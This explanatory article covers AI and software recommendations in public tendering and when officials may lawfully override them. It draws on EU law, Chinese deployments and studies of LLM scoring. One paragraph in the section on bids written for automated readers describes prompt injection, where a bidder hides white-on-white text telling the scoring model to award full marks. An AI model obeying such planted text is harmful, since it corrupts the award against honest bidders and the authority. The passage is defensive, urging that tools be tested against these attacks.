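# Human override of automated recommendations in public procurement

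## Who decides a public tender, and where does software make a recommendation?

Public procurement is the buying of goods, services and building works by ministries, cities, hospitals and other public bodies. It accounts for about 13 per cent of GDP in the 38 mostly rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), according to its September 2025 report *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*. Larger purchases usually go through a tender, in which the public body announces what it wants and how it will choose, suppliers send in offers, and the body must choose in the way it announced. Some public bodies now use software to check, score, rank or flag those offers, while an official remains legally responsible for the award. Whether that official can still disagree with the software depends a good deal on the stage at which it is used and who receives its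 output.

### From notice to contract

Suppose a city wants to replace the lifts in its hospital. The city is the contracting authority, the public body that buys and awards the contract. Its staff write a specification and publish a notice with the award criteria, which they will use to compare the offers. The criteria usually have weights, and in this case price counts for 50 per cent, technical quality for 30 per cent and maintenance for 20 per cent. Once published, the criteria bind both the city and the suppliers. Five firms submit formal offers, called bids, before the deadline.

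Someone, often a procurement officer, first checks whether each bid is admissible, meaning that it arrived on time, includes the required certificates and comes from a firm that the law does not bar. A bid that fails may be rejected before anyone assesses its merits. Members of the evaluation panel score the remaining bids on every quality criterion, and a formula scores the prices. The panel then writes a report that ranks the bids and usually recommends a winner. If a price looks unrealistically low, the authority normally asks the firm to explain it before deciding what to do with the bid.

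Panel membership varies. In Chinese works tenders, outside experts make up at least two thirds of the panel, and the organisers draw them at random from an official pool (吉, 2026, *AI评标，如何守住裁量边界*, Zhejiang Daily). The random draw protects the fairness of the procedure, but it also means that an engineer who specialises in rivers may have to judge a reservoir project. An official in Zhejiang province's water department told the newspaper that experts may spend seven of every ten hours of evaluation checking qualifications, past projects and staff lists. Much of the case for software is that it could reduce the time spent on these checks.

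The awarding official, called the source selection authority in US federal procurement, decides who wins the contract. The panel only advises, though in a small purchase one person may do both jobs. The contracting authority then notifies the losing bidders. In the European Union, it must normally wait at least ten days before signing the contract, so that a losing firm has time to bring a bid protest, a formal challenge before a review body or court. The review body checks whether the contracting authority followed the law and its own criteria. If it did not, the review body usually sets the award aside or calls for a new evaluation. Review bodies do not generally rescore the bids and choose a winner themselves.

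Auditors come later, sometimes by years, and need no complaint to begin. They work from the file to check whether the authority spent the money properly, or whether a run of awards suggests fraud. Software already helps with such checks. *AI抓贪官，找陈年旧账里的破绽* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in the Zhejiang city of Jiangshan, an AI comparison of 26 bidders' scores for a street-lighting project helped investigators identify an official who had taken bribes and was sentenced in November 2025. At least four provincial-level regions of China have rechecked old projects this way since the start of 2026. The contracts were signed long before, so these checks can expose a bad award but give nobody a recommendation to accept or refuse.

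### Four points at which software can recommend

A decision-support system is software that produces a score, ranking, flag or draft report that a person should consider before deciding. It can be used at four points in a tender.

Software first makes a recommendation at the admissibility stage. Zhejiang's water department uses a system that splits a tender's requirements into checkpoints, 122 of them in one river scheme, and tests each bid against them. According to 吉, the system is claimed to cut the work on each bid from ten minutes to under ten seconds, with 99.9 per cent accuracy. Even a rare error matters at this stage, because a bid that the panel wrongly rules out may never get a proper reading.

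Software can also recommend the score on a single criterion. *广州招投标系统有了“智慧大脑”* (陈, 2026), a local newspaper report, describes some construction tenders in Guangzhou in which AI marks the objective criteria and experts confirm the marks. The city's trading exchange puts the accuracy above 93 per cent. Zhejiang is more cautious with the technical part of a bid, where experts decide the mark after considering comments generated by the software.

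A bid is abnormally low when its price makes the authority doubt that the firm can perform the contract. Software can flag a suspect price by comparing it with rival bids or past contracts, but the flag doesn't establish whether the firm can do the work. A lift company may bid low because it has spare engineers that year, or because it forgot to include scaffolding in its price.

Finally, software can warn about a supplier or the procedure itself without assessing the merit of the bids. In Hefei, in China's Anhui province, a system compared two supposedly independent bids for a sewer pipeline and found 456 matching passages, 101 identical images and 44 shared typing errors, according to Xinhua's *AI sparks regulatory revolution in bidding in east China province* (2026). Such an alert may go to the panel, a regulator or the police, and the awarding official may not see it.

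### Three kinds of calculation

The technique behind an output determines how a person can check it. A fixed-rule calculation applies a rule written beforehand, such as giving the lowest price full marks or failing a bid without the safety certificate. Anyone who has the rule can redo the calculation by hand. If the rule comes from the published criteria, the panel has no power to change it, so a member who disagrees with the result must show that the input was wrong.

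A statistical model uses similar past cases to estimate how likely it is that a set of bids is rigged or that a supplier will fail to deliver. Its estimates can be sound on average but wrong about a particular supplier, and the official may know why. For example, the supplier's one disastrous contract may have been for a building that flooded.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that can summarise, compare and score written bids. Its output is a written judgement, often with reasons. This is the easiest of these outputs to read but in some ways the hardest to check, because the reasons may sound right even when the model has overlooked a passage or invented one. The reader therefore has to go back to the bid. The Hefei developers try to limit invented content by tying the output to specific regulations.

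Published descriptions do not always make clear which technique a system uses. South Korea's competition authority uses a system called BRIAS to detect bid-rigging. The OECD, in its review of how governments carry out its procurement recommendation, describes a formula that produces a score and a threshold above which officials should gather more information. *AI in public procurement*, a survey of examples by the Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit that promotes open contracting data, lists the same system as a machine-learning model. Other systems combine techniques. For Zhejiang's system, more than 30 water engineers spent about half a year turning their practice into some 2,000 review rules and nearly 200,000 items of specialist text, which the developers put on top of Alibaba's general-purpose LLM, Qwen. An expert who doubts one of the system's comments would need to know whether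 a rule or the language model produced it.

### What counts as an override

To override a software output is to reject or change it before it takes effect. Changing the published award criteria is not an override. If the city decides halfway through the tender that maintenance should have counted for more, it is changing the terms of the competition, whatever the software recommended.

Overrides take three forms, and different people make them. A panel member may correct a score. For example, if the software gave a lift company four out of ten for response times, she might raise it to seven after finding the night-shift rota in an annex. The awarding official may reject the recommended winner and either pick another bidder or send the report back. An official may also dismiss an alert that two bids share paragraphs, after deciding that both firms copied them from the same manufacturer's brochure.

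These acts differ in who is likely to notice them. A bidder who loses first place because an official refuses a recommendation has a strong reason to protest. When an official dismisses an alert, the suspected firm has no reason to complain, and its rivals may never learn of the alert. Corrected scores fall between these cases and are easier to notice if the file keeps both the original and the corrected score.

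### Too much trust, too little, and trust when it suits

*Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a guide for the public sector by Zerilli et al., describes automation bias as deferring to a system so much that the operator overlooks or ignores evidence that it is failing. The guide also sees a legal danger that office-holders may in effect hand over discretion the law gave them to an algorithm, or to the company that wrote it.

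Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output despite contrary evidence. For example, the software marks a bid as missing its fire-safety certificate, and the engineer rules the bid out even though she has seen the certificate in an annex. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the software did not flag it. For example, two of the lift bids contain the same odd misspellings, but no alert appears, so the panel assumes the bids are fine and does not compare them side by side as it once would have. An official's power to override does little to prevent errors of omission, because there is no output to reject.

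Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. For example, a facilities manager who once saw software misread a table now ignores its breakdown forecasts, although they have been more accurate than his over several years. Scepticism alone is not algorithm aversion. The OECD cites research in which most procurement managers doubted AI because they believed that a buyer's skill, especially in negotiation, is tacit and cannot be transferred to a machine. They may be right, and the research measured their opinions without comparing their performance with a tool's.

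Selective adherence means following automated advice mainly when it matches what one already believes. For example, a panel member who likes the hospital's current lift company accepts the software's low mark for a newcomer without checking it, but checks the annexes closely when the current company gets a low mark. Each of her corrections may be justified, but her choice of which marks to check is biased.

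These examples are illustrations rather than findings, but they show why a count of overrides proves little. A panel that accepts 95 per cent of the software's marks may be deferring to the software, or the marks may be right 95 per cent of the time. Telling which requires an independent measure of the right mark, which procurement seldom has because nobody carries out the losing bids.

### How far such tools are in use in 2026

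The broadest figures come from a survey that the OECD sent out in June and July 2024 to 38 countries that adhere to its procurement recommendation and five candidates for membership (OECD, 2025). Among the 40 that responded, 70 per cent used "innovative technologies" to improve transparency, 68 per cent for control and oversight, 58 per cent for administrative efficiency and 53 per cent for risk management. These figures are a poor measure of AI use because the technologies include cloud storage, data analytics and digital building models, which are the most common. Only 13 per cent had a chatbot or other virtual assistant in the national purchasing system. The OECD reports no share for the use of these technologies to evaluate bids.

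The OECD's 2025 report on AI in government found little dedicated research on AI in public procurement and a fairly low level of AI maturity there. It lists the assessment of bids under untapped potential, as something AI could do. Of the AI functions that procurement platforms offer, 54 per cent support planning before the tender, 31 per cent the tender itself and 4 per cent the supply phase. These figures do not show how many authorities use the functions.

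A more recent collection from the Open Contracting Partnership, dated July 2026, covers 37 government uses. These are selected examples, so their proportions can't be generalised to all governments. Few entries involve anything close to scoring bids. The entry for South Africa's National Treasury describes algorithms that score suppliers on competence and on black economic empowerment. Hansel, Finland's central purchasing agency, launched pilots in 2023 to analyse tender documents and process firms' requests to join standing lists of suppliers. Nearly all the others extract data, classify spending, answer questions, draft documents or look for fraud. Brazil's ALICE, for example, looks for fraud by screening tenders for auditors. Estonia's chatbot for buyers and suppliers resolves 83 per cent of ordinary queries, and its makers deliberately kept automated decisions out of it.

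The Open Contracting Partnership says that many projects never get past the pilot stage. Simon Cox, a policy analyst at the OECD, made a similar point in eolas Magazine's *Digital procurement must deliver transformation*. He said that AI is fairly easy to pilot in procurement but much harder to use widely, in a field he called risk-averse and legalistic.

Drafting tools can shape an award without evaluating any bids. The Free Press Journal's *Five Firms Shortlisted For Govt AI Procurement Platform* reports that India's government has shortlisted five companies to build a platform that would write tender documents and suggest eligibility criteria and evaluation parameters. Officials would keep final responsibility for every output. But if they let a poor criterion through, it binds the panel once the notice is published, and no override during evaluation can fix it. Federal News Network's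 *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) noted in October that no US federal acquisition rule governs how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids. That leaves unclear how many agencies do so.

China is the clear exception to this picture of pilots and back-office tools. In February 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main planning body, and seven other agencies issued a plan for AI in tendering. Xinhua reported that a first group of provinces and cities should be using AI to assist evaluation, check documents and detect collusion by the end of 2026, and the rest of the country a year later. The agencies wrote that AI conclusions do not replace the independent judgement of those involved or alter their legal responsibilities, according to EFE's *China presenta una hoja de ruta para integrar la IA*. As well as assisting evaluation,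 AI is meant to supervise the decisions of review committees, The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* reported.

In Hefei the software has evaluated live bids. For one purchase of lifts it produced a report in 15 minutes, compared with three and a half hours for five experts, and the panel approved its conclusions unanimously. Local officials also cite a 91.17 per cent rate of "unanimous expert adoption" across 657 cases that the AI had monitored and experts later reviewed. That figure comes from the system's operators through the state news agency. The experts already had the AI's findings in front of them when they decided whether to adopt them, so the rate is as consistent with deferential experts as with an accurate tool.

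Zhejiang has gone furthest towards routine use. Its water department tried the system on several projects from April 2026, extended it across the province in September and plans to cover all water-project tenders by the end of the year. In one pilot, the experts' assessments differed from the AI's by 5.1 per cent on average, and the department says the gap was more than three quarters smaller than before AI assistance. The department takes this as a sign of consistent standards, but automation bias would also narrow the gap, and the department has published no independent check of which marks were right.

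The experts there keep the legal power to decide. But after the evaluation, the department reviews cases in which they differed widely from the AI and adds them to its supervision and credit records, which makes disagreeing risky for an expert. Zeng Zhen, chief engineer of the provincial water design institute, told 吉 that the AI may undervalue an innovative design because the historical data contains nothing like it. A good expert would then have to differ widely from the AI, and would end up in the same records as a careless or corrupt one unless the reviewers can tell them apart.

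## How does software turn bids into scores and a ranking?

The software often calculates a bid's score by multiplying the panel's rating on each criterion by the criterion's weight and adding up the products. In the State of Ohio's *Evaluation Scoring for RFP # DEV23OEE01*, for example, the staffing criterion has a weight of 30. One firm's rating of 3.5 became 105 points, while its two rivals each had a rating of 4 and received 120 points. A half-point difference in rating was worth 15 points, so a small correction by one person can matter a good deal when two bids are close.

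A formula has to convert each bid's price into points before it can be added to the quality score. Under guidelines from the Georgia Department of Administrative Services (2026), the US state can compare bids on lowest cost, total cost of ownership or savings, but the method must match the one stated in the tender documents. The total score is then the technical score plus the cost score.

Tendios' *Bid Evaluation*, a vendor's product page, describes a tool that calculates price points, flags abnormally low bids using a formula from Spanish procurement law, and leaves quality ratings to a jury. The published price formula is fixed, but an official can override the flag, and that decision may change the price points the formula gives every other bid.

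### How a losing bid can change the winner

One common formula is:

price points = maximum points × (lowest price ÷ this bid's price)

The cheapest bid gets the maximum points for price, and a bid that costs twice as much gets half. Every bid's price points therefore depend on the lowest price in the competition, whoever offered it.

In a hypothetical tender, price is worth up to 40 points and quality up to 60. Bids A and B are both respectable. Bid C is very cheap but of poor quality.

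| Bid | Price | Quality points | Price + quality, C excluded | Price + quality, C admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 40 + 40 = 80 | 20 + 40 = 60 |
| B | 125 | 46 | 32 + 46 = 78 | 16 + 46 = 62 |
| C | 50 | 10 | – | 40 + 10 = 50 |

Without C, A wins by two points because it leads B by eight on price and trails by six on quality. C's price is half of A's, so admitting C halves the price points of both A and B, even though their bids have not changed. A's lead on price falls to four points, B's lead on quality stays at six, and B wins by two.

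If L is the lowest admitted price, A scores 40 × L × (1/100 − 1/125), or 0.08 × L, more points than B on price. B scores six more points than A on quality, so the two tie when L is 75. If any admitted bid is priced below 75, B ranks ahead of A, even if that low bid finishes last.

Suppose the software flags C as abnormally low. If the official accepts the flag and rejects C, A gets the contract. If she asks C for an explanation, finds it convincing and dismisses the flag, B gets it. She may think she is deciding only about C, which loses either way, when she is actually choosing between A and B. An official who already knows the scores could also make that choice deliberately, through a decision about C that looks proper. Bidders can exploit the formula as well. An expensive firm with good quality marks gains if a friendly company submits a low bid that has no chance of winning.

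Some formulas avoid the problem. If the authority measures each price against a fixed sum, such as a published budget, A's points do not depend on whether C is in the competition. But the authority has to choose such a formula before it publishes the notice.

### How an LLM marks a written bid

Software can't use a formula to judge the quality of text such as a maintenance plan, so some authorities are now trying LLMs. The Georgia Technology Authority's *AI-Powered Vendor Evaluation Lightens the Load in Government Procurement* describes an experiment that the state ran between January and May 2025. It includes the prompts, the written instructions that the team gave the model, and these illustrate the usual sequence quite well.

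The city buying hospital lifts might score bids partly on how fast a firm responds to breakdowns. The software first converts each bid into plain text, using character recognition for scanned pages, then searches for passages relevant to that criterion. Georgia's prompt specifies a table that sets each mandatory question beside the exact words in the bid that answer it. For the lifts, the search might find a promise that an engineer will arrive within two hours, and perhaps the night-shift rota if it covers the annex.

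The model next compares these passages with the criterion and the rating scale. Georgia's scale runs from "No Response" through "Poor", "Marginal", "Adequate" and "Good" to "Excellent". In response to one prompt, the model gives a rating, a justification that cites the bid, and a summary of strengths, weaknesses and gaps. In response to another, it rates its confidence in the score from 1 to 5. The document describes this figure as "not statistical", so evaluators can't assume that ratings with a confidence of 5 are right in any particular share of cases. With further prompts, the model collects the supporting quotations and lists the files. Human evaluators can then change the rating and add notes, and the rating goes into the same weighted sum as before.

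An LLM generates all of this piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. It produces a rating such as "good" in the same way as the rest of the text.

Another way to get a ranking is to have the model compare bids two at a time. In *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025) did this with research proposals at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. N proposals form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so five need only ten comparisons but fifty need 1,225, far too many for people. The team turned the wins and losses into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each proposal a strength s and assumes that proposal i beats proposal j with probability s<sub>i</sub> ÷ (s<sub>i</sub> + s<sub>j</sub>). For example, a proposal with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 three times out of four. A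 computer finds the strengths that best fit the results.

Ding and colleagues call this pairwise method logically superior to separate scoring because it compares every proposal with every other one. Its drawbacks for a public tender are that a bid's rank can depend on which other bids are in the pool, as with bid C, and that the method ranks bids without scoring them on the published criteria.

### Where the marks go wrong

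Exact quotations protect well against invented content, because anyone can search the bid for them. Missed content is harder to catch. If the software doesn't read the annex with the rota, the model will rate the firm's response plan as lacking detail, even though every quotation in its rationale is genuine. Models also tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text. Marques, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications*, dealt with this in a Portuguese funding programme by giving the model only the sections the evaluation team had identified as relevant to each task. This helps if the applicant put the information in the expected section.

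A model can also mark a bid on something that nobody asked for. *Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) gives an example from a test that used answers from a company chatbot rather than bids. Five models marked the same answers for relevance, accuracy and completeness. The prompt defined completeness as covering the information needed to respond to the question. One answer explained why the chatbot could not supply a diagram. Google's Gemini models gave it full marks, but an OpenAI model gave it half marks because the answer offered no follow-up suggestions or alternative resources, neither of which the definition mentions. In a tender, the bid would lose points under a criterion that the authority had never published.

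Marks also change from one run to the next. Lau had each model mark every answer ten times, at two settings of "temperature", which controls how much chance enters into the choice of words. Most of the models still varied at zero, especially on completeness, although the output should in theory be the same every time. Gemini's variation fell almost to nothing, while Anthropic's models hardly improved and sometimes became less consistent. Some outputs also did not follow the required format, so the software reading them recorded wrong or invalid scores.

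In the invented tender, A leads B by two points when C is out of the competition. If the model gives A 40 for quality on Monday but 37 on Tuesday, the contract goes to B even though no one has overridden the software. Averaging several runs would reduce this chance variation, but it wouldn't help if the software misses the same annex every time.

The model's rationale for a mark is more text from the same process that produced the mark, and it may omit what actually influenced the mark. Officials may still read it as an account of how the model arrived at the mark. Georgia's prompt puts the score before the justification, so the model may be justifying a mark it has already written. The Oak Ridge prompt puts summaries, a comparison and reasoning before the winner, which the team expects to make the choice more reliable. Neither order guarantees that the stated reason determined the result.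 An evaluator can test a rationale by deleting the passage it praises from the bid and running the model again. If the mark stays the same, the passage probably wasn't the reason for it.

### Checking facts is easier than judging quality

Supply Chain Now's *AI Is Good at Picking Qualified Suppliers* summarises the most relevant test, a 2026 study by McKinley, Dohmen and Castillo of 123 real proposals for 31 State of Ohio projects, mostly large, text-heavy bids for IT services. The researchers had three models (OpenAI o3, Grok-3-Mini and DeepSeek R1) mark the proposals repeatedly and compared the results with the scores of experienced procurement staff. The models agreed fairly well with the staff and gave fairly stable marks on compliance, such as whether a bid included the required certificates and documents. But the same proposal could get noticeably different marks from one run to the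 next on the qualities that distinguish good bids, such as innovation, past experience or the plan for doing the work. The summary gives no figures for the size of these differences, so an authority can't tell from it how often they would change the winner.

This pattern is a problem for ranking bids because most serious bidders meet the minimum requirements, so the parts with the least stable marks usually decide the contest. The summary suggests that a person should closely read any part where the marks are unstable. That seems sensible, but an authority has to run the model more than once to notice the instability.

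The Portuguese study found something similar outside procurement, in two programmes that hand out public money. One reimbursed households for energy-saving improvements such as solar panels. It drew some 80,000 applications with about eleven documents each, and an LLM compared applicants' claims with their invoices and certificates. The system marked matching items "No Verification Needed" and sent mismatches to a reviewer. In a check of about 7,000 items from 200 applications, 88 per cent of the outputs were accurate, and most errors were minor or easy to spot. The system rarely passed an item that was wrong. Reviewers became about 20 per cent more productive, and the share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8 to 20.4 per cent. Marques and colleagues take the fall in appeals as a sign of fewer mistakes, but this is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

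The other programme helped small firms to expand abroad, and reviewing its applications took more judgement. The team tested the model on 764 past applications that people had reviewed without AI. The task was to identify the activities that qualified for funding and label them as marketing or organisational. The model's answers matched the reviewers' about 70 per cent of the time, and matched the applicants' more often. One of the eight reviewers accepted only 64 per cent of activities, while each of the others accepted at least 93 per cent. On eligibility, the model matched that reviewer in only 58 per cent of cases, the lowest figure of the eight. This is weak evidence, because the reviewer handled just 17 applications, but it is what one would expect if the model tends to accept applicants' claims, which would be a flaw in evaluating bids.

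The Georgia Technology Authority reports better results than any of these, in an award entry for a tool it built. It used the tool in a multi-million-dollar technology purchase with thousands of pages of bids. According to the entry, evaluation took about half as long, scoring was over 90 per cent consistent, and bias in decisions fell by roughly 30 per cent. The entry does not give the number of bids or evaluators, the model's error rate, or what was compared to measure consistency. The 90 per cent figure could mean that the model repeated its own marks or that it matched the evaluators' marks. The entry lists "empirical validation" among its future enhancements. The time saving is plausible, since the Portuguese team also found one, but the other results are best treated as unverified claims.

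### What agreement with human scorers can prove

Nearly all of these tests use human scores as the standard, but people are not very consistent either. Roush and Clark (2026) open their webinar for practitioners, *Using AI to Evaluate RFP Responses*, with a complaint they expect the audience to recognise: three people used the same scorecard on the same proposal and gave it a 2, a 4 and a 3. Because a model can't agree with raters who disagree with each other, *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) treats the agreement among human raters as the practical ceiling for an automated scorer on subjective criteria.

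Some models reach that ceiling. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), three recent LLMs reviewed 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The study measured agreement as one minus the gap between a reviewer's score and the average score of the other human reviewers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Human reviewers averaged 0.835, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 0.882, GPT-5.5 got 0.811 and Gemini 3.5 Flash got 0.791. Claude was therefore closer to the average human than a typical human was, but a reviewer who gives every paper a middling score will usually be close to the average too. The study also compared scores with the conference's decisions. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, Claude's scores would rank the accepted one higher about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Such scores are useful information about a paper, but a losing bidder would be unlikely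 to accept them as the reason for an award.

The Oak Ridge study went further than most because it looked for a standard other than human opinion. Scientists apply for time on the laboratory's neutron instruments, up to three experts score each proposal, and the best proposals are accepted. Ding and colleagues took 20 rounds of past applications for three instruments, had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare every pair, and measured how closely the resulting ranking matched the human one using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 between rounds and was typically around 0.6. When the team removed the 10 per cent of proposals on which the two rankings differed most, it rose to at least 0.5 in every round, though removing the worst disagreements would be expected to raise it. The team also broke ties in each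 ranking using the other, which tends to increase the correlation a little.

They then tested whether the model's order or the human order better predicted the papers that came out of the accepted proposals. On their measure, a random order would average 0.5. For one instrument the model's order scored 0.481 and the human order 0.474; for another, 0.542 and 0.514. The differences were not statistically significant, and the team correctly concludes that the model was no worse than the experts. However, neither did clearly better than chance. Publications may be a poor measure of merit, and the test covers only proposals that the experts had already accepted. Still, if the experts' order does not track quality well, matching it is little evidence that the model can judge quality. The cost difference is much clearer. The team puts a human review at about $55 and a machine comparison at less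 than half a cent, so even with the extra comparisons the human process costs hundreds of times more.

Researchers sometimes have to create the human standard they test a model against. *Evaluating SBIR Proposals*, a study of US defence research contracts for small firms, tested whether a model could sort proposals into competitive and non-competitive ones. Human evaluators did not normally sort them that way, so the study counted a proposal as non-competitive if its human score fell in the bottom quarter. A model could reproduce that split closely and still not help choose among the competitive proposals.

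Agreement between reviewers and software is least informative when the reviewers have already seen the software's answer. In the Portuguese programme for small firms, the team measured how similar the model's summaries were to the reviewers' own. The similarity was 0.77 out of 1 for 50 past applications that reviewers had summarised without help, and 0.99 for 11 new ones summarised with the tool. Measures of shared wording rose from below 0.35 to above 0.9. Marques and colleagues see this as progress towards standard evaluations. But people writing independently don't produce nearly identical text, so the reviewers probably kept most of the model's wording. They may have checked it carefully first, but the similarity score can't show whether they did. The adoption rates from Hefei have the same weakness.

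Checking one model's scores with a second model may help less than it seems to. *LLM-as-evaluator in Strategy Research* (2026) cites work on ranking business models that recommends using several language models for greater reliability, and doing so can cancel out random errors. But in *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), a study of essays by graduate students, the models' scores agreed with one another far more than with people's scores. If two models make the same mistake, comparing their scores won't reveal it.

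### Bids written for an automated reader

*Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*, a note by the law firm Burr & Forman, discusses a US solicitation that tells bidders software may read their proposals, but promises that government staff alone will make the final judgements. Bidders also use AI to prepare their bids. Bird & Bird's *AI in tenders* describes an Italian dispute, decided by the Council of State in October 2025, in which the winning firm had declared that it used ChatGPT for parts of its technical bid.

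A firm that expects software to read its bid will sensibly repeat the wording of each criterion in a heading, answer it directly below and keep anything important out of the annexes. This is legitimate, and firms have long done much the same for tired human panels. It becomes a problem when only the wording improves. An LLM can rewrite a vague maintenance plan to address every phrase of the criterion, at almost no cost to the bidder. A model that scores bids on matching phrases may then give the plan a high mark, even though the firm has no more engineers than before.

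Roe and Turnipseed (2026), in *Keeping Humans in Command*, expect bids to converge as firms use similar tools trained on past winners. They worry that an unusual but better solution will lose marks because it doesn't resemble earlier successes, and that small firms and newcomers will suffer most. This is an argument about US federal procurement, not an experiment. But if bids do grow more alike, the ranking will depend on smaller differences, which the models marked least consistently in the Ohio results.

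The tool that a bidder uses might even affect how closely the evaluator's model agrees with human raters. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, a laboratory study, people completed tasks using different LLMs, and both human raters and another LLM marked the results. The correlation between the LLM's marks and the human marks was 0.483 for work done with Claude models. For work done with GPT models it was 0.179, too low to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. The samples were small enough that the gap may be due to chance. But an authority that checked only the overall agreement would miss such a gap, which would matter to bidders whose tool produced work that the model marked less reliably.

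A dishonest bidder can go further and hide an instruction in a document, for example in white letters on a white page, telling the model to give the bid full marks. This is called prompt injection. A person reading the page won't see the instruction, but the software extracts it along with the rest of the text. Roe and Turnipseed want agencies to test their tools against such attacks before using them on real bids.

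## When may an official lawfully depart from the ranking?

An official who finds that a hidden instruction in a bid has inflated its mark may correct the mark, because the bid did not earn it under the published award criteria. She may not then award the contract to the firm she thinks would do the best job if her reasons fall outside those criteria. Officials have more discretion in many other public decisions that software now informs. A social worker who receives a computer's risk score for a family, for example, can usually weigh anything relevant to the child's safety. A contracting authority has less freedom because it has told suppliers in advance what will count, and they have spent money on bids designed to meet those criteria.

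The EU's main procurement law, *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), requires authorities to award contracts on the criteria they have set. Under Article 67, those criteria must not give the authority "an unrestricted freedom of choice". The authority must also publish the weight of each criterion. It may give the weight as a range or, where weighting is impossible for objective reasons, list the criteria in descending order of importance. A range or list gives evaluators more discretion than a fixed weight, but the authority must set it before any bids arrive.

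Officials have substantial discretion in judging how well a bid meets a criterion, but almost none to change which criteria count after the notice is published.

### Three disagreements over the same lifts

Suppose the software ranks the bids for a hospital lift contract, putting firm A first with 82 points and firm B second with 80. The awarding official thinks B should win, but whether she can lawfully choose it depends on her reason.

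The official may have found that the software misread B's bid. It gave B four out of ten for maintenance because it missed the night-shift rota in an annex, and the panel agrees that the bid deserves seven. Maintenance carries 20 points, so the three extra marks add six points and B wins by 86 to 82. The official must make this correction, because otherwise she would be awarding the contract on something other than the criteria. She should also check whether the software missed annexes in the other bids, because correcting only B's would favour B.

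If B's maintenance plan is unclear, Article 56 of the directive lets the authority ask B to clarify or complete it, provided that the authority treats all bidders equally and national law doesn't forbid the request. The Court of Justice of the EU has held that such a request must not lead to what is in effect a new bid, so B can't use its reply to submit a better plan.

A mark also needs correcting when the software has applied an unpublished criterion. One model, for example, took points off a chatbot's answer because it offered no follow-up suggestions. The law firm K&L Gates, in a note for Western Australian councils on Mondaq, lists assessment against unstated criteria among the legal risks of using AI on tenders. It advises councils to make sure they can show that they assessed bids strictly against the stated criteria.

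An official who accepts that the marks are sound but prefers B, perhaps because she now thinks the city gave price too much weight, must still award the contract to A, the top-ranked bidder. She could have argued about the weights before the city published the notice, and she can do so again for the next tender. In practice, it can be hard to distinguish correcting an unsound mark from changing one to favour B, because quality marks depend on judgement and two careful engineers might give the same plan a six and a seven. An official who wants B to win can look for marks to adjust, and each change may be defensible on its own.

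Changing the software's instructions would be harder to justify than changing a mark. In *TNS Dimarso* (2016), the Court of Justice held that an authority need not publish its detailed scoring method, but should in principle fix it before opening the bids, and that the method cannot alter the criteria or their weights. The case did not involve AI, but a prompt setting out how a model should mark a maintenance plan looks very much like part of a scoring method. An authority that rewrote the prompt after an unwelcome ranking and ran the model again would therefore be in a weak legal position.

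The hardest disagreement is over a concern that no criterion covers, such as when a procurement officer hears that the maker of A's control units is about to stop producing them. Paris and Esmail, in *Analysing the potential pitfalls of “AI-judication” in Public Procurement*, argue that human evaluators can take account of market forces and supply problems, especially in small economies, while software will miss them unless someone enters the information and ranks its importance. They are probably right about what people know, but their argument goes too far if it means that evaluators may take points off a bid for a fact that none of the criteria mentions. That would be the same legal mistake as the model's use of an unpublished test.

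### Lawful ways to refuse the first-ranked bid

Under the directive, the official can depart from the ranking over a concern about A only if the concern fits one of several other rules. The simplest is that a bid must comply with the specification. If that required spare parts to be available for fifteen years and A can't supply them, A's bid fails however many points it has. The authority may also refuse the best bid if it establishes that the bid breaches the environmental, social or labour law that applies to the contract.

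Article 57 covers faults in the bidder itself. An authority must exclude firms convicted of certain crimes, such as corruption and fraud. It may exclude others, for example where it has "sufficiently plausible indications" of collusion or can show grave professional misconduct. It can exclude a firm at any point in the procedure. A firm may respond to most of these grounds with evidence that it has corrected the problem, for example by paying compensation and reorganising its staff.

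These grounds are narrower than the warnings software can produce. A statistical model might estimate that A has a 30 per cent chance of failing to deliver. The directive allows exclusion for poor past performance only if the firm showed significant or persistent deficiencies on an earlier public contract that led to early termination, damages or a comparable sanction. A prediction does not meet this test, though the official can use it as a reason to look through A's record. If the record is clean, she has to let A compete.

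If a system flags a bid as abnormally low, Article 69 of the *Rules on Public Contracts* requires the authority to ask the bidder to explain its price. The bidder might cite an efficient production method, unusually favourable conditions or an original design. The authority may reject the bid only if the evidence does not satisfactorily account for the price, although it must reject a bid that is low because the firm breaks environmental, social or labour law. An official who removes a flagged bid without asking for an explanation therefore acts unlawfully, even if the flag was correct.

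This rule dates back at least to *Fratelli Costanzo* (1989), which concerned a contract for work on a football stadium in Milan. Italian law excluded any bid below a threshold calculated from the average of the bids. The Court of Justice held that a state could not use a mathematical criterion to exclude bids automatically, without letting the firms explain them. A modern system may calculate its threshold in a more elaborate way, but there is no obvious reason why that should change the answer.

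If none of these rules applies, the authority can still cancel the tender, and the Court of Justice does not require exceptional circumstances. In *Croce Amica One* (2014), an Italian health body abandoned an ambulance tender when only one bidder was left and prosecutors were investigating that firm's legal representative. The representative had not been convicted, so the grounds for exclusion were not met, but the court accepted that the body could decline to award the contract at all. The court mentioned a changed economic context and too little competition as possible reasons for cancelling. National law can be stricter, and a bidder can ask for a review of the cancellation.

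If the official cancels the tender, she can refuse A but cannot choose B. The hospital waits longer for its lifts, all five firms have to bid again, and A may win again. But she can add a criterion on spare parts to the new notice. Under the law, this is how she should deal with a concern she had not thought of before.

### What the proposed EU regulation would change

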